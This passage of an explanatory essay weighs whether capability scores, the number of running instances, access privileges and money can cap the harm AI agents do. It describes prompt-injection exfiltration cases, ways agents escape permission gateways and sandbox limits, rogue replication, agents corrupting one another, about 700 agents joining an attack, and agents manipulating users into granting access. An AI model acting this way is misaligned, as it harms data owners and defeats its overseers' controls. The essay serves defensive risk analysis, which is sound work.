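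Developers' own thresholds track harm more closely than compute does because they describe particular dangerous abilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the Critical level for cybersecurity at a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level. This classification is far more informative to a regulator than a FLOP count, because the level has no compute requirement, and a model could use ten times as much compute as one at this level without reaching it.

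A capability threshold, though, has a weakness as a cap on harm that compute doesn't. A cap requires an upper bound on what a model can do, and tests give only a lower bound. If testers fail to get a model to break into a system, someone with better prompts, better tools or more patience may still succeed. The gains from post-training and tools suggest how large the difference can be.

Accidents can also be severe when the software has very little capability. The program in the English reactor accident could do nothing more sophisticated than hold its valves still, but the reactor overheated. A low capability score would not have meant that the people working nearby were safe.

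Even a perfect capability score would measure the wrong kind of quantity, because it would be intensive. Intensive quantities, such as temperature, don't add up when two lots are put together, as extensive quantities such as mass do. Propane has 46 megajoules in every kilogram, whether it is in a camping stove's canister or a 10-tonne tank. That figure is the E in the TNT formula, and it doesn't measure how much propane there is.

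Capability behaves like E, the energy per kilogram of fuel. Two copies of a model have the same capability score as one, and a copy in a sealed test environment has the same score as a copy that runs a company's network. OpenAI has limited access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so the two groups can do very different things with essentially the same model. An engineer multiplies E by M, the mass of the fuel, to get a total in tonnes of TNT. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to M may be the number of copies at work.

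## Does the number of running instances cap the harm?

Copies of an AI system are harder to count than kilograms of fuel, partly because one set of weights loaded onto a group of chips can serve many conversations at once. Here, an instance means one conversation, or one agent with its own task, tools and credentials, because this smaller unit is more useful for judging harm.

### What the chips allow

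Every instance needs inference compute, the computing power that runs a model after training. Each token costs a certain number of FLOP, so the chips limit how many tokens all the instances can produce together:

tokens per second = speed of all the chips × utilisation / FLOP per token

Inference compute caps the total output of all running instances, but the number of instances also depends on how fast each one works. Chips that produce a million tokens a second can run 20,000 instances at 50 tokens a second, or 100,000 at 10.

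In October 2025 Epoch AI used this relationship to estimate how many "digital workers" a company like OpenAI could deploy. It measured hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, to run models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 can carry out 1,979 trillion operations a second at the low precision suited to running models. At full speed, 480,000 of them would manage about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30% and arrived at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

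GPT-5 probably uses between 50 and 300 billion weights to produce a token, which takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP at two FLOP per weight. The chips could then produce between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch also estimated the number of tokens from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other companies' software that calls the model, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of about 19 trillion.

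Most of the uncertainty comes from converting tokens into workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would match about 80 million workers. But a model often uses far more tokens than a person does for the same job. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has timed people on software tasks. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At eight such tasks a day, 19 trillion tokens would do the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people.

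Epoch combined these figures into a median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. The equivalence holds only for tasks that GPT-5 can do.

An older method divides the available compute by the amount a human brain is assumed to use. If a brain carries out about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for only about 100,000 workers. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is about 70. Both methods start from the same chips and differ only in the compute assumed per worker.

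The hardware has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these end-of-2025 estimates, which cover research and training as well as inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
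| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. Half of its year-end total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, 1.8 times the number used to reach the median of 7 million workers. If nothing else had changed, the median would be about 13 million. Spending has continued to rise. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

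Direct counts of agents are rarer and much smaller. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running simultaneously, while by Epoch's method a chip fleet the size of Anthropic's could support millions of human-equivalent workers. Epoch's method covers everything the chips could do, including answering ordinary chat messages, so it doesn't show how many agents are running.

### Actions per hour and damage per action

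The number of agents does limit how quickly they can act as a group. Suppose each agent produces 50 tokens a second and uses 2,000 tokens to decide on and carry out an action. One agent can then take 90 actions an hour, and 30,000 agents can take 2.7 million.

A limit on the number of running instances is useful when harm builds up in small amounts. If all 30,000 agents did nothing but issue mistaken $20 refunds, they would lose at most $54 million an hour, and an operator who stopped them after ten minutes would limit the loss to $9 million. The number of instances limits how fast the harm grows but not the possible total, just as the width of a dam's gates limits the flow of water but not the size of the reservoir.

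Even the hourly limit applies only to actions the agents choose one at a time. An agent can use a few thousand tokens to write an ordinary program that repeats one action a million times. The program runs on a cheap computer and uses no inference compute, so counting instances would miss almost all of this activity.

Inference compute doesn't limit the damage from a single action either. A model could write the command that opens the gates of the one-cubic-kilometre reservoir in about a dozen tokens. At 600 billion FLOP per token, this takes about 7 × 10¹² FLOP, which a single H100 running at a tenth of its top speed can do in less than a twentieth of a second. One agent with access to the gate controls could do far more physical damage than 30,000 agents that can only draft letters, so an accident can be large even when few instances are running.

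### When every copy has the same fault

The number of instances matters more when they fail together. Engineers call it common-cause failure when many units fail at once because they share a fault. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The paper also argues that AI systems tend to fail together more than human employees do, which is one reason why methods of supervising staff may not work for AI.

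Suppose 10,000 instances each fail on one day in 10,000. If the failures are independent, one instance fails per day on average, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If one shared fault causes every failure, all 10,000 fail on the same day about once in 27 years, and none fail on other days.

Both fleets have the same average number of failures, but over ten years the first operator would see about 3,650 failures and the second would most likely see none. The second operator might reasonably conclude that its fleet was safer.

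Instances of one model can share many faults because they have the same weights. A prompt that makes one instance ignore its restrictions may work on all of them, and a bad update can reach every instance on the same day.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of this result. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, although the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. In their model, the harm from agent k is

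Lₖ = aₖ J + ξₖ

Here ξₖ (xi) is the harm from agent k's own mistakes, which are independent of the other agents' mistakes. J is a shock common to the whole fleet, equal to M with probability p and zero otherwise, and aₖ measures how strongly it affects agent k.

To judge the fleet, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. Let s be the share of cases that counts as worst, μ the average of ξ, and 1 the average of a. Provided the shock is no more common than the worst cases (p ≤ s), the expected shortfall per agent approaches

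M p / s + μ

as the fleet grows. The ordinary average harm per agent is M p + μ, which is always smaller if the shock can happen at all. The number of agents appears in neither expression. Adding agents averages out their separate mistakes, much as a bank averages out its losses by lending to many unconnected borrowers, but the shock affects them all and doesn't average out.

For the 10,000 instances, if M is one failure per agent, p is one in 10,000, s is 1% and μ is zero, the formula gives 0.01 failures per agent, or 100 across the fleet. The table compares this result with the one for a fleet a hundred times larger.

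| Instances | Failures on an average day | Average over the worst 1% of days, independent faults | Average over the worst 1% of days, shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 to 5 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 130 | 10,000 |

When instances fail independently, bad days in the larger fleet are only about 30% worse than the average day. With a shared fault, bad days are 100 times worse than average at either fleet size, so the total harm on those days grows in proportion to the number of instances.

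The number of instances could therefore help cap the harm, because a shared fault can't do more harm than the number of instances times the most that one instance can do. But that maximum per instance, M, is hard to determine. Nagaraj and Lee take it as given, describe their numbers as illustrative, and say that estimating real values is an open problem.

Agents can also fail together because one corrupts another. Nagaraj and Lee model this as an epidemic. The branching ratio, β (beta), is the average number of other agents that a corrupted agent corrupts in turn. Below 1, an outbreak stops after a few agents, however large the fleet is. Above 1, it can spread to a share S of the whole fleet, where

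S = 1 − e^(−βS)

If each agent exchanges messages with ten others and passes on the corruption 5% of the time, β is 0.5 and the outbreak stays small. At 20%, β is 2 and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into ten sealed groups caps an outbreak from one starting point at about 8%, but an attacker who starts one in every group can still reach about 80%.

Using several different models makes a shared fault less likely, but Nagaraj and Lee show that agents may still act together if they follow one another more closely under stress. Communication between agents is already a practical concern. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

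### Can the count grow during an event?

The number of instances fails the conservation test. Many cloud services automatically start extra copies when demand rises, and an agent with suitable tools can start other agents to help with its task.

The chips are more like tanks of propane, because each one is in a single data centre at a time and the world's total grows only as fast as factories make more. But a developer can quickly increase its share by renting. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to the company now called SpaceXAI. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

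OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at that time, so a ceiling that allowed for renting would have to include other companies' chips. Epoch roughly estimates that the world has 16 million working H100-equivalents. Its 2025 estimate works out at about 15 workers per chip, so the global ceiling would be over 200 million workers. It would also keep rising, because the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025.

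A developer's own count also leaves out copies that other people run from released or stolen weights. At 15 workers per chip, 1,000 rented H100-equivalents could support about 15,000 workers, with a range of 800 to 600,000 across Epoch AI's interval. This assumes that whoever holds the weights runs them as efficiently as OpenAI does, which a small group might not manage. Renting the chips would cost $48,000 a day at $2 an hour each, close to what Epoch estimates Anthropic paid in 2024.

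In 2024 METR considered a more extreme case, in which agents outside human control obtain hardware and run copies of themselves. No developer's records would show how many copies were running. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* found no decisive barrier to such a population reaching thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, though the models of the time were not capable of this. In August 2025 METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to cause a catastrophe through rogue replication, but developers have since released more capable models, so that judgement doesn't settle the matter for current systems.

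### Who could count the agents?

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their logs could cover most of the hardware. But a provider couldn't tell from rental records alone whether 1,000 chips were running a thousand agents, running a hundred thousand, or training a new model.

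Developers can see individual requests on their own services, but their models also run elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and Epoch AI thinks the hardware for this may be up to 25% as large as OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may not have operational control over that hardware. A regulator who wanted one total for OpenAI would have to decide whose inventory those copies belong to.

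Regulators could limit the speed of computation instead of counting agents. Anthony Aguirre of the non-profit Future of Life Institute suggests a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model, the top speed of about 50,000 H100s, in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* (2025). Companies holding the hardware would report its total computation to a government agency, and any tightly connected cluster faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 500 H100s, would need regular permission to keep operating. The agency could lower the limit as better algorithms got more out of each operation.

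Epoch's estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP a day for OpenAI works out to an average of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second. That is slightly over Aguirre's limit if the whole fleet counts as one system, but it might not. Aguirre counts only computation that could have changed a given output, so two clusters whose instances never exchange information would count separately. A faulty update installed on both could still cause all their instances to fail on the same day.

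A ledger would record the agents themselves. In *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a writer who teaches nuclear accounting proposes tracking agents much as inspectors track nuclear material. Each agent would have a verifiable identity, a record of what it can do, and a history of which agents it came from. The ledger would record four events: the creation of an agent, a fork (one agent becoming two), a merge (two agents replaced by one), and retirement. Then

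agents now = agents before + created + forks − merges − retired

Suppose a company begins the month with 1,000 agents. It creates 200 and retires 120, and there are 50 forks and 30 merges. The ledger should show 1,100. If an inspector finds 1,130 running, the company has to explain the other 30. Under the proposal, confidence in the total would fall whenever logging failed and recover only after an independent check, as happens when inspectors lose track of nuclear material. According to the essay, no institution has yet adopted such a system as a standard.

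Theft of a model's weights is harder to detect than theft of uranium because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. An inspection can find a shortage of uranium, but after the weights were copied, the records would still match the inventory. The extra agents would be discovered only if someone inspected the hardware running them.

Some of the most careful safety documents omit even simple counts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues found that it did not specify the number of deployed instances or explain what would happen when DeepMind updated the model. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment"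 meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They attributed such gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

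## Do an agent's access privileges cap the harm?

An agent's access privileges are the accounts, files, tools and actions that its credentials allow it to use. Because of these privileges, an agent that can open a dam's gates is more dangerous than thousands of agents that can only draft letters. Security engineers call everything that an agent's actions can reach its blast radius. Depending on the agent, that might be customer records, bank accounts, servers or dollars.

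*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius more exactly, as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to make a new authorization decision. An agent's blast radius depends on its credentials, its file permissions, the networks and tools it can use, and any other services that will act on its behalf. A prompt instruction not to delete anything does not remove any of this access.

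Engineers treat the blast radius as a limit on damage because an agent cannot misuse a tool it doesn't have. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies this to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A hidden instruction can make an agent email confidential documents to a stranger, but only if the agent can send things outside the company. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) extends the point to agents that go wrong without an attacker. The underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the agent's tools determine whether the misbehaviour becomes a harmful action. A list of permissions could then indicate how much harm an agent can do, as the gauge on a propane tank shows how much fuel it holds.

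Engineers try to keep that list short. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes how a coding assistant can have far more access than a task requires. The assistant is connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in projects called repositories. With an older type of access token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two tools that only read. Someone reportedly used a malicious instruction in a public repository to make an agent copy its user's private repositories into public view. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this.

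But the user's next task might be to fix a broken program, which requires permission to change code, and the task after that might involve another repository. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends several layers of restriction on an agent, such as a sealed process, limits on files and networks, and a spending cap, but notes that tighter restrictions make the agent less capable.

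### What an agent can pass on

Agents often hand work to other agents. A coordinating agent asked for a report might give parts of the job to sub-agents, which can delegate in turn. Muruaga, an independent researcher, designed a system that checks every action from outside the model, and proved that under this system authority cannot spread as it passes down such a chain.

In this system each agent pᵢ has a list of resources it may use, R(pᵢ). Each resource r has a score between 0 and 1, blast(r), for how much damage its misuse could do. Each agent also has a ceiling, β_max, and a running total, β_consumed, of the scores already used up along the chain. The agent's maximal blast radius is

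BR_max(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ) }

The symbol ∩ means "the items on both lists". An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is on its list and the score fits within what remains of its budget. The theorem is that

BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁)

so everything a sub-agent can reach was already within reach of the agent that delegated to it.

When an agent delegates, the infrastructure computes the sub-agent's list by removing items from the parent agent's list, and never adds any. The sub-agent's ceiling cannot be higher than its parent's, and its running total starts at the parent's total, so its remaining budget cannot be larger. The sub-agent therefore cannot be permitted to do anything its parent could not. The same argument applies at every later handover.

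The score's default weights are 0.4 for the number of people or systems affected, 0.4 for how hard the damage is to reverse, and 0.2 for how sensitive the data is. A company's main database might rate 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, for a score of 0.88. The table uses Muruaga's illustrative scores and default rule that each sub-agent gets 70% of its parent's ceiling. The coordinator has a ceiling of 0.90, and all five resources are on every agent's list.

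| Resource | Score | Coordinator (0.90 left) | Sub-agent (0.63 left) | Sub-agent, if the coordinator had already used a team document (0.23 left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's calendar entry | 0.14 | yes | yes | yes |
| Shared team document | 0.40 | yes | yes | no |
| Customer's personal record | 0.72 | yes | no | no |
| Sending external email | 0.78 | yes | no | no |
| Main database | 0.88 | yes | no | no |

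The theorem guarantees only that the blast radius doesn't grow, so without the 70% rule it could stay the same at every handover. The proof also doesn't depend on the scores being accurate. If the company had mistakenly scored its main database at 0.1, the theorem would still hold and every agent in the table could reach the database.

The scores also have no common unit. A resource that scores 0.88 is vital to the business at both a bank and a bakery, but the losses could differ by a factor of a million. The measure can therefore rank resources within a company, but it fails the comparability test across companies.

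### Tests with a hijacked model

Muruaga ran 3,154 test instances, some of which reused the same tasks. In the harshest tests, he assumed the attacker already controlled the model. He let the agent take one legitimate step and then inserted the attacker's command directly, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and workplace messaging. Protection cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money to an outsider from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The rate for destructive attacks, such as deleting files, fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and the rate for attacks that altered records or bookings fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

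Most of the protection against theft came from a separate rule, which Muruaga calls composition closure. It forbids certain combinations of actions within one session, such as reading confidential documents and then sending an external message. The direct evidence for the delegation theorem is 99 simulated chains of two to eight handovers, all of which gave the expected result.

The InjecAgent benchmark contains 544 attempts to steal data, and the system blocked them all. It also contains 510 attempts to do harm directly, and 60.4% of these got through because each consisted of a single action that the agent had permission to take. To stop them, the system would have to inspect the details of each request, such as who receives a payment. This is consistent with the view that privileges limit the worst case without making ordinary misuse rare.

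The protection also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a person could approve some of the blocked actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks himself, so the results don't show how the system would perform in a working company.

### When the assumptions don't hold

Muruaga's theorem requires the list to shrink, the budget to accumulate and the scores to stay consistent at every handover. A gateway enforces these conditions, and Muruaga assumes that attackers cannot compromise the gateway. Composition closure also requires someone to classify each tool by the type of action it performs and list every dangerous combination, and the whole attack must take place within one session.

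Parkinson and colleagues similarly assume that every route by which an agent can act passes through the component that issues its credentials, and they call this the most demanding assumption in their scheme. But a tool may come with its own stored password, or a server may keep an old token, and the agent can then cause effects that no list of its permissions includes.

In Muruaga's own tests on a benchmark called Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the classifier had mislabelled two tools for sending data out as tools for writing data. With the correct label, an existing rule would have blocked both tools.

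Real tools can be harder to classify. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which hidden instructions made it put confidential data into the web address of an image. Displaying the image was enough to send the data out, so an agent may be able to leak data even if its owner has removed its email tool. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) adds that the meaning of a command depends on its arguments and on the state of the system. For example, a command to delete a folder is harmless if the folder is empty.

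The guarantee also depends on the list of forbidden combinations including every dangerous one. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the rules for InjecAgent, successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The office tasks in AgentDojo use eight types of action, which can form 28 pairs and 336 ordered sequences of three different types. For these tasks, Muruaga forbids seven pairs and eight longer sequences.

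Two permissions together can allow more harm than the sum of what each allows alone. Suppose one agent can read 1,000 confidential documents but can't send anything out, and another can send email but can't read the documents. Neither can leak them, but an agent with both permissions can leak all 1,000. An owner who assessed each permission separately and added up the results would get a ceiling of zero leaked documents. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of security threats, notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools.

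An attacker can also split the combination across sessions by having the agent read a document in one and send it in another. Muruaga's system allows this because its record of past actions lasts only one session. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a session end only when the agent's memory of it is gone, but accept that their rule cannot track information passed to an unrelated agent.

### Keys to other resources

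The most serious problem for a ceiling is that one resource may hold the key to others, as when a program finds a reservoir's password in an email. Suppose a company grants an agent four resources: a calendar, a shared folder, a list of customer complaints and a code repository. Someone has left a password in the repository that opens 40 internal systems. One of those systems stores a key that opens 2,000 customer accounts. The agent's permissions list four resources, but it can reach

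4 + 40 + 2,000 = 2,044

An analyst can do this count for any system by starting with the granted resources, adding everything that they open, and repeating until nothing new appears:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ { everything that a key in Rₖ opens }

Here R₀ has 4 members, R₁ has 44 and R₂ has 2,044. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agent authorization, describes a similar method that defines the scope of an attack as all the resources the attacker can reach in a graph of permissions.

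If the other 2,040 resources accept requests only through Muruaga's gateway, the keys are useless to the agent and the answer remains 4. But most passwords work for anyone who has them, so the agent might be able to bypass the gateway, in which case the theorem would not apply.

An error in this count can be far larger than an error in weighing fuel. If an inspector overlooks 1% of the propane in a depot, the ceiling is 1% too low. If the analyst overlooks the key to the customer accounts, the count is 44 instead of 2,044, too low by a factor of 46. Such oversights are easy to make. If each of the 44 resources has an independent 1% chance of holding an unrecorded key, the chance that at least one does is 36%. However, deleting the password from the repository would cut the reach from 2,044 to 4, a far larger reduction than Kletz could hope for from removing one pipe.

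METR (2026) describes a case of this kind among its own staff. A researcher who had no access to sensitive data was running agents on a rented cloud computer that was open to the internet and protected by a Google login. The program for managing the agents, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off the login check. This let attackers steal a key stored on the computer, which gave access to METR's account for using public AI models. METR believes they did not reach its most sensitive data.

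An agent's reach can also extend through other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's direct blast radius from its effective one, which accounts for influence between agents. In a worked example, the two are equal for four of five agents, but the fifth has a direct radius of about 0.05 and an effective radius of about 0.22, roughly four times as large. A reviewer who checked only each agent's own permissions would consider the fifth the safest.

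### Access that changes over time

Most credentials carry far more access than their holders use. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's finding that accounts in several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. An agent might use ten of its 1,000 permissions in a normal year. The harm it could do would look small from its activity log, but an injected instruction can make it use any of the other 990.

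Companies rarely take away unused permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. It found methods for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them when circumstances change. An agent can therefore keep a permission long after the user who agreed to it would no longer do so.

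An unchanged permission can become more dangerous. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that agents acquire new skills and tools over long use, which changes what they can do with an old permission. An agent that can barely write a program can do little damage with permission to run programs on a server, but it can do much more after an upgrade. They propose a fixed ceiling set by the user. Evidence produced by the agent could justify giving it more authority below the ceiling but could never raise the ceiling.

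People can raise the cap on an agent's access, and they readily do. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably reasonable, but a user who agrees almost every time is not much of a barrier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Participants had approved most of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for. Letting people write rules in advance protected them less well, partly because they mostly wrote rules telling the agent to ask. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that a highly capable system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access.

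This means that privileges, like the number of instances, fail the conservation test unless something outside the agent prevents them from growing. Parkinson and colleagues propose doing this with a budget. An agent would start with a few permissions and borrow others for a limited time, with more powerful ones costing more. Their guarantee for any period is

extra authority × time held ≤ starting budget + refill rate × length of period + top-ups approved by the owner

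With a budget of 600 units, a refill of 5 units a minute and no top-ups, an agent could use at most 900 units in an hour. Reading one extra resource uses one unit a minute, so the agent could read at most 15 extra resources for the whole hour. The actual number would be lower because the units used per resource rise with repeated requests and with the sensitivity of the combination.

In a simulated attack with these settings, a hijacked agent tried to collect private repositories. It obtained eight and kept each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget ran out. A separate rule against combining private data, untrusted text and an outside channel stopped it from publishing them. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration. They say the budget limits exposure, not harm, because a leak can take seconds.

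### Stored records as an inventory

Data resembles propane more than permissions do. A database with 50 million customer records can leak at most 50 million of them, whatever the attacker or the agent does. The owner can count the records beforehand, and the totals for two databases can be added if they have no customers in common.

An agent can leak at most the records it can reach, which may be far fewer than the owner holds. If it can open only one table of 2 million records, it can leak at most 2 million. The owner can also slow a leak with a rate limit. At 100 records a minute, the agent would need about two weeks to copy the whole table, so the owner would have time to notice.

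Backups lower the ceiling for deletion but not for disclosure, because they can restore deleted records but can't make leaked ones secret again. Suppose the company adds 5,000 records a day to the table and backs it up every night to a system the agent can't access. The agent could leak 2 million records but permanently destroy only the 5,000 or so added since the last backup. If it could also delete the backups, it could destroy all 2 million. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends putting control of backups in a separate administrative system for this reason.

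Researchers have also estimated the largest possible breach from past cases, without counting the records anyone holds. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015, revised 2016), Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette studied 619 breaches reported between 2007 and April 2015, each involving more than 50,000 items of personal information. They used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating the size of events rarer than any on record. They estimated a maximum of about 200 million items and expected it to grow by half, to about 300 million, over the next five years.

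The existence of a maximum makes a large difference to the estimates. The chance that a large breach exceeds x items follows the formula

P(size > x) = [(x/u)^(−α) − (ν/u)^(−α)] / [1 − (ν/u)^(−α)]

where u is the threshold of 50,000, ν (nu) is the maximum, and α (alpha) measures how quickly large breaches become rare. For 2015, ν was 224 million and α was about 0.36, so the chance of exceeding 10 million items was about 10%. Without a maximum, an α below 1 would make the average size infinite, because a few enormous breaches would outweigh all the others. An insurer who wanted to know the expected loss would need the ceiling as much as the record of past breaches.

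Yahoo's later announcements showed that the estimate was far too low. In 2016 the company disclosed a 2014 breach of at least 500 million accounts and a separate 2013 breach of more than one billion. In 2017 it raised the figure for the 2013 breach to all three billion accounts it had at the time, about 15 times the estimated maximum. That breach had already happened when Wheatley and colleagues collected their data, but nobody had reported it. They had also left out breaches of unknown size, which were almost 40% of the total.

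The number of records gave a much more accurate ceiling. Yahoo had three billion accounts in 2013, and that year's breach affected all of them. Data is so easy to copy that an attacker can take everything, so the worst case for a database is realistic, unlike the worst case for propane.

Wheatley and colleagues found that larger organisations have larger and more frequent breaches, with breach size and frequency each rising roughly as the 0.6 power of the organisation's size. A company ten times larger would have breaches about four times as large. The researchers measured company size by stock market value, as a rough substitute for the amount of data a company holds and the number of places an attacker could get in.

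Once a record has leaked, criminals can sell it repeatedly, and it can leak again from another company. Wheatley and colleagues expected the total number of leaked items to double in five years to four billion, more than the number of internet users. The number of records a company holds therefore limits what one breach can expose, but not the harm that follows. Records also vary in value. Wheatley and colleagues cite an average loss of $213 per stolen item, but a single leaked password could cost far more if it gives access to a bank's payment system.

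Many of the harms an agent can cause don't involve a stock of records. Zhang and Jiang list eight ways an agent can hurt the organisation that deploys it. One is taking consequential decisions without permission, as when Air Canada's chatbot committed the airline to refund terms it had not authorised. A tool that sends messages or creates records doesn't draw on a fixed stock, so any limit on the harm has to come from a quota or from the money available to honour the promises made through it.

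### Counting permissions in practice

Tool lists are the easiest evidence to collect. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, used public listings to catalogue 177,436 MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. He sorted them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it, and tools that act by changing something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use over the period, measured by downloads, but he couldn't see whether anyone ran the tools they downloaded.

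Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are hard to inventory because their reach is so broad. A tool that sends one type of cryptocurrency has a fairly clear reach, but a browser can reach any site where the user has an account. Agents can also add tools themselves. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers (the programs that supply the tools) in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026.

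Software can produce a more detailed audit. *AgentBound* (2025) tested a program that works out which permissions an MCP server needs. Across 48 servers and 17 types of permission, it agreed with human-written descriptions in 787 of 816 cases (96%), but it matched the full description for only 28 of the 48 servers. Full matches matter more for setting a ceiling on harm, because one missing permission can make the ceiling too low, while an unnecessary one only makes it too high.

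Neither method reveals credentials that people informally give to AI tools. In *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey by Okta, which sells login and access software, 16% of employees said they shared login credentials and passwords with AI tools. An employer's list of the access it has granted its agents would not include those passwords.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides some of the best evidence about the most capable agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. According to Meyers's summary for a law firm's clients, *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings*, METR saw none of the four impose strict, universal limits on what agents could access, or require human review in every case. Agents typically had permissions similar to those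 of the employee who started them, although one company gave its agents separate credentials with tailored limits. In a related METR survey of people who work with advanced agents, about 40% said they let agents run any command for low-stakes work.

An agent with an employee's permissions can do at least as much damage as that employee could, so a company would have to know what each employee can access before it could put an upper limit on the harm its agents could do. Outsiders know much less, because the companies could have METR remove or anonymise private information about them before it published its report.

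## Does the money it controls cap the harm?

An auditor who can't list everything an agent's passwords open can still read a bank balance. Money looks like the best of the five candidates because it comes closest to behaving like propane. It has a unit, so an auditor can add up dollars from different accounts. A payment moves money without creating any, so the books have to balance:

balance now = balance before + money paid in − money paid out

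The agent can pay out at most the account's starting balance if the account has no credit and nobody pays anything in. The owner can look up that balance beforehand, and every account has a named holder.

### A wallet with no credit

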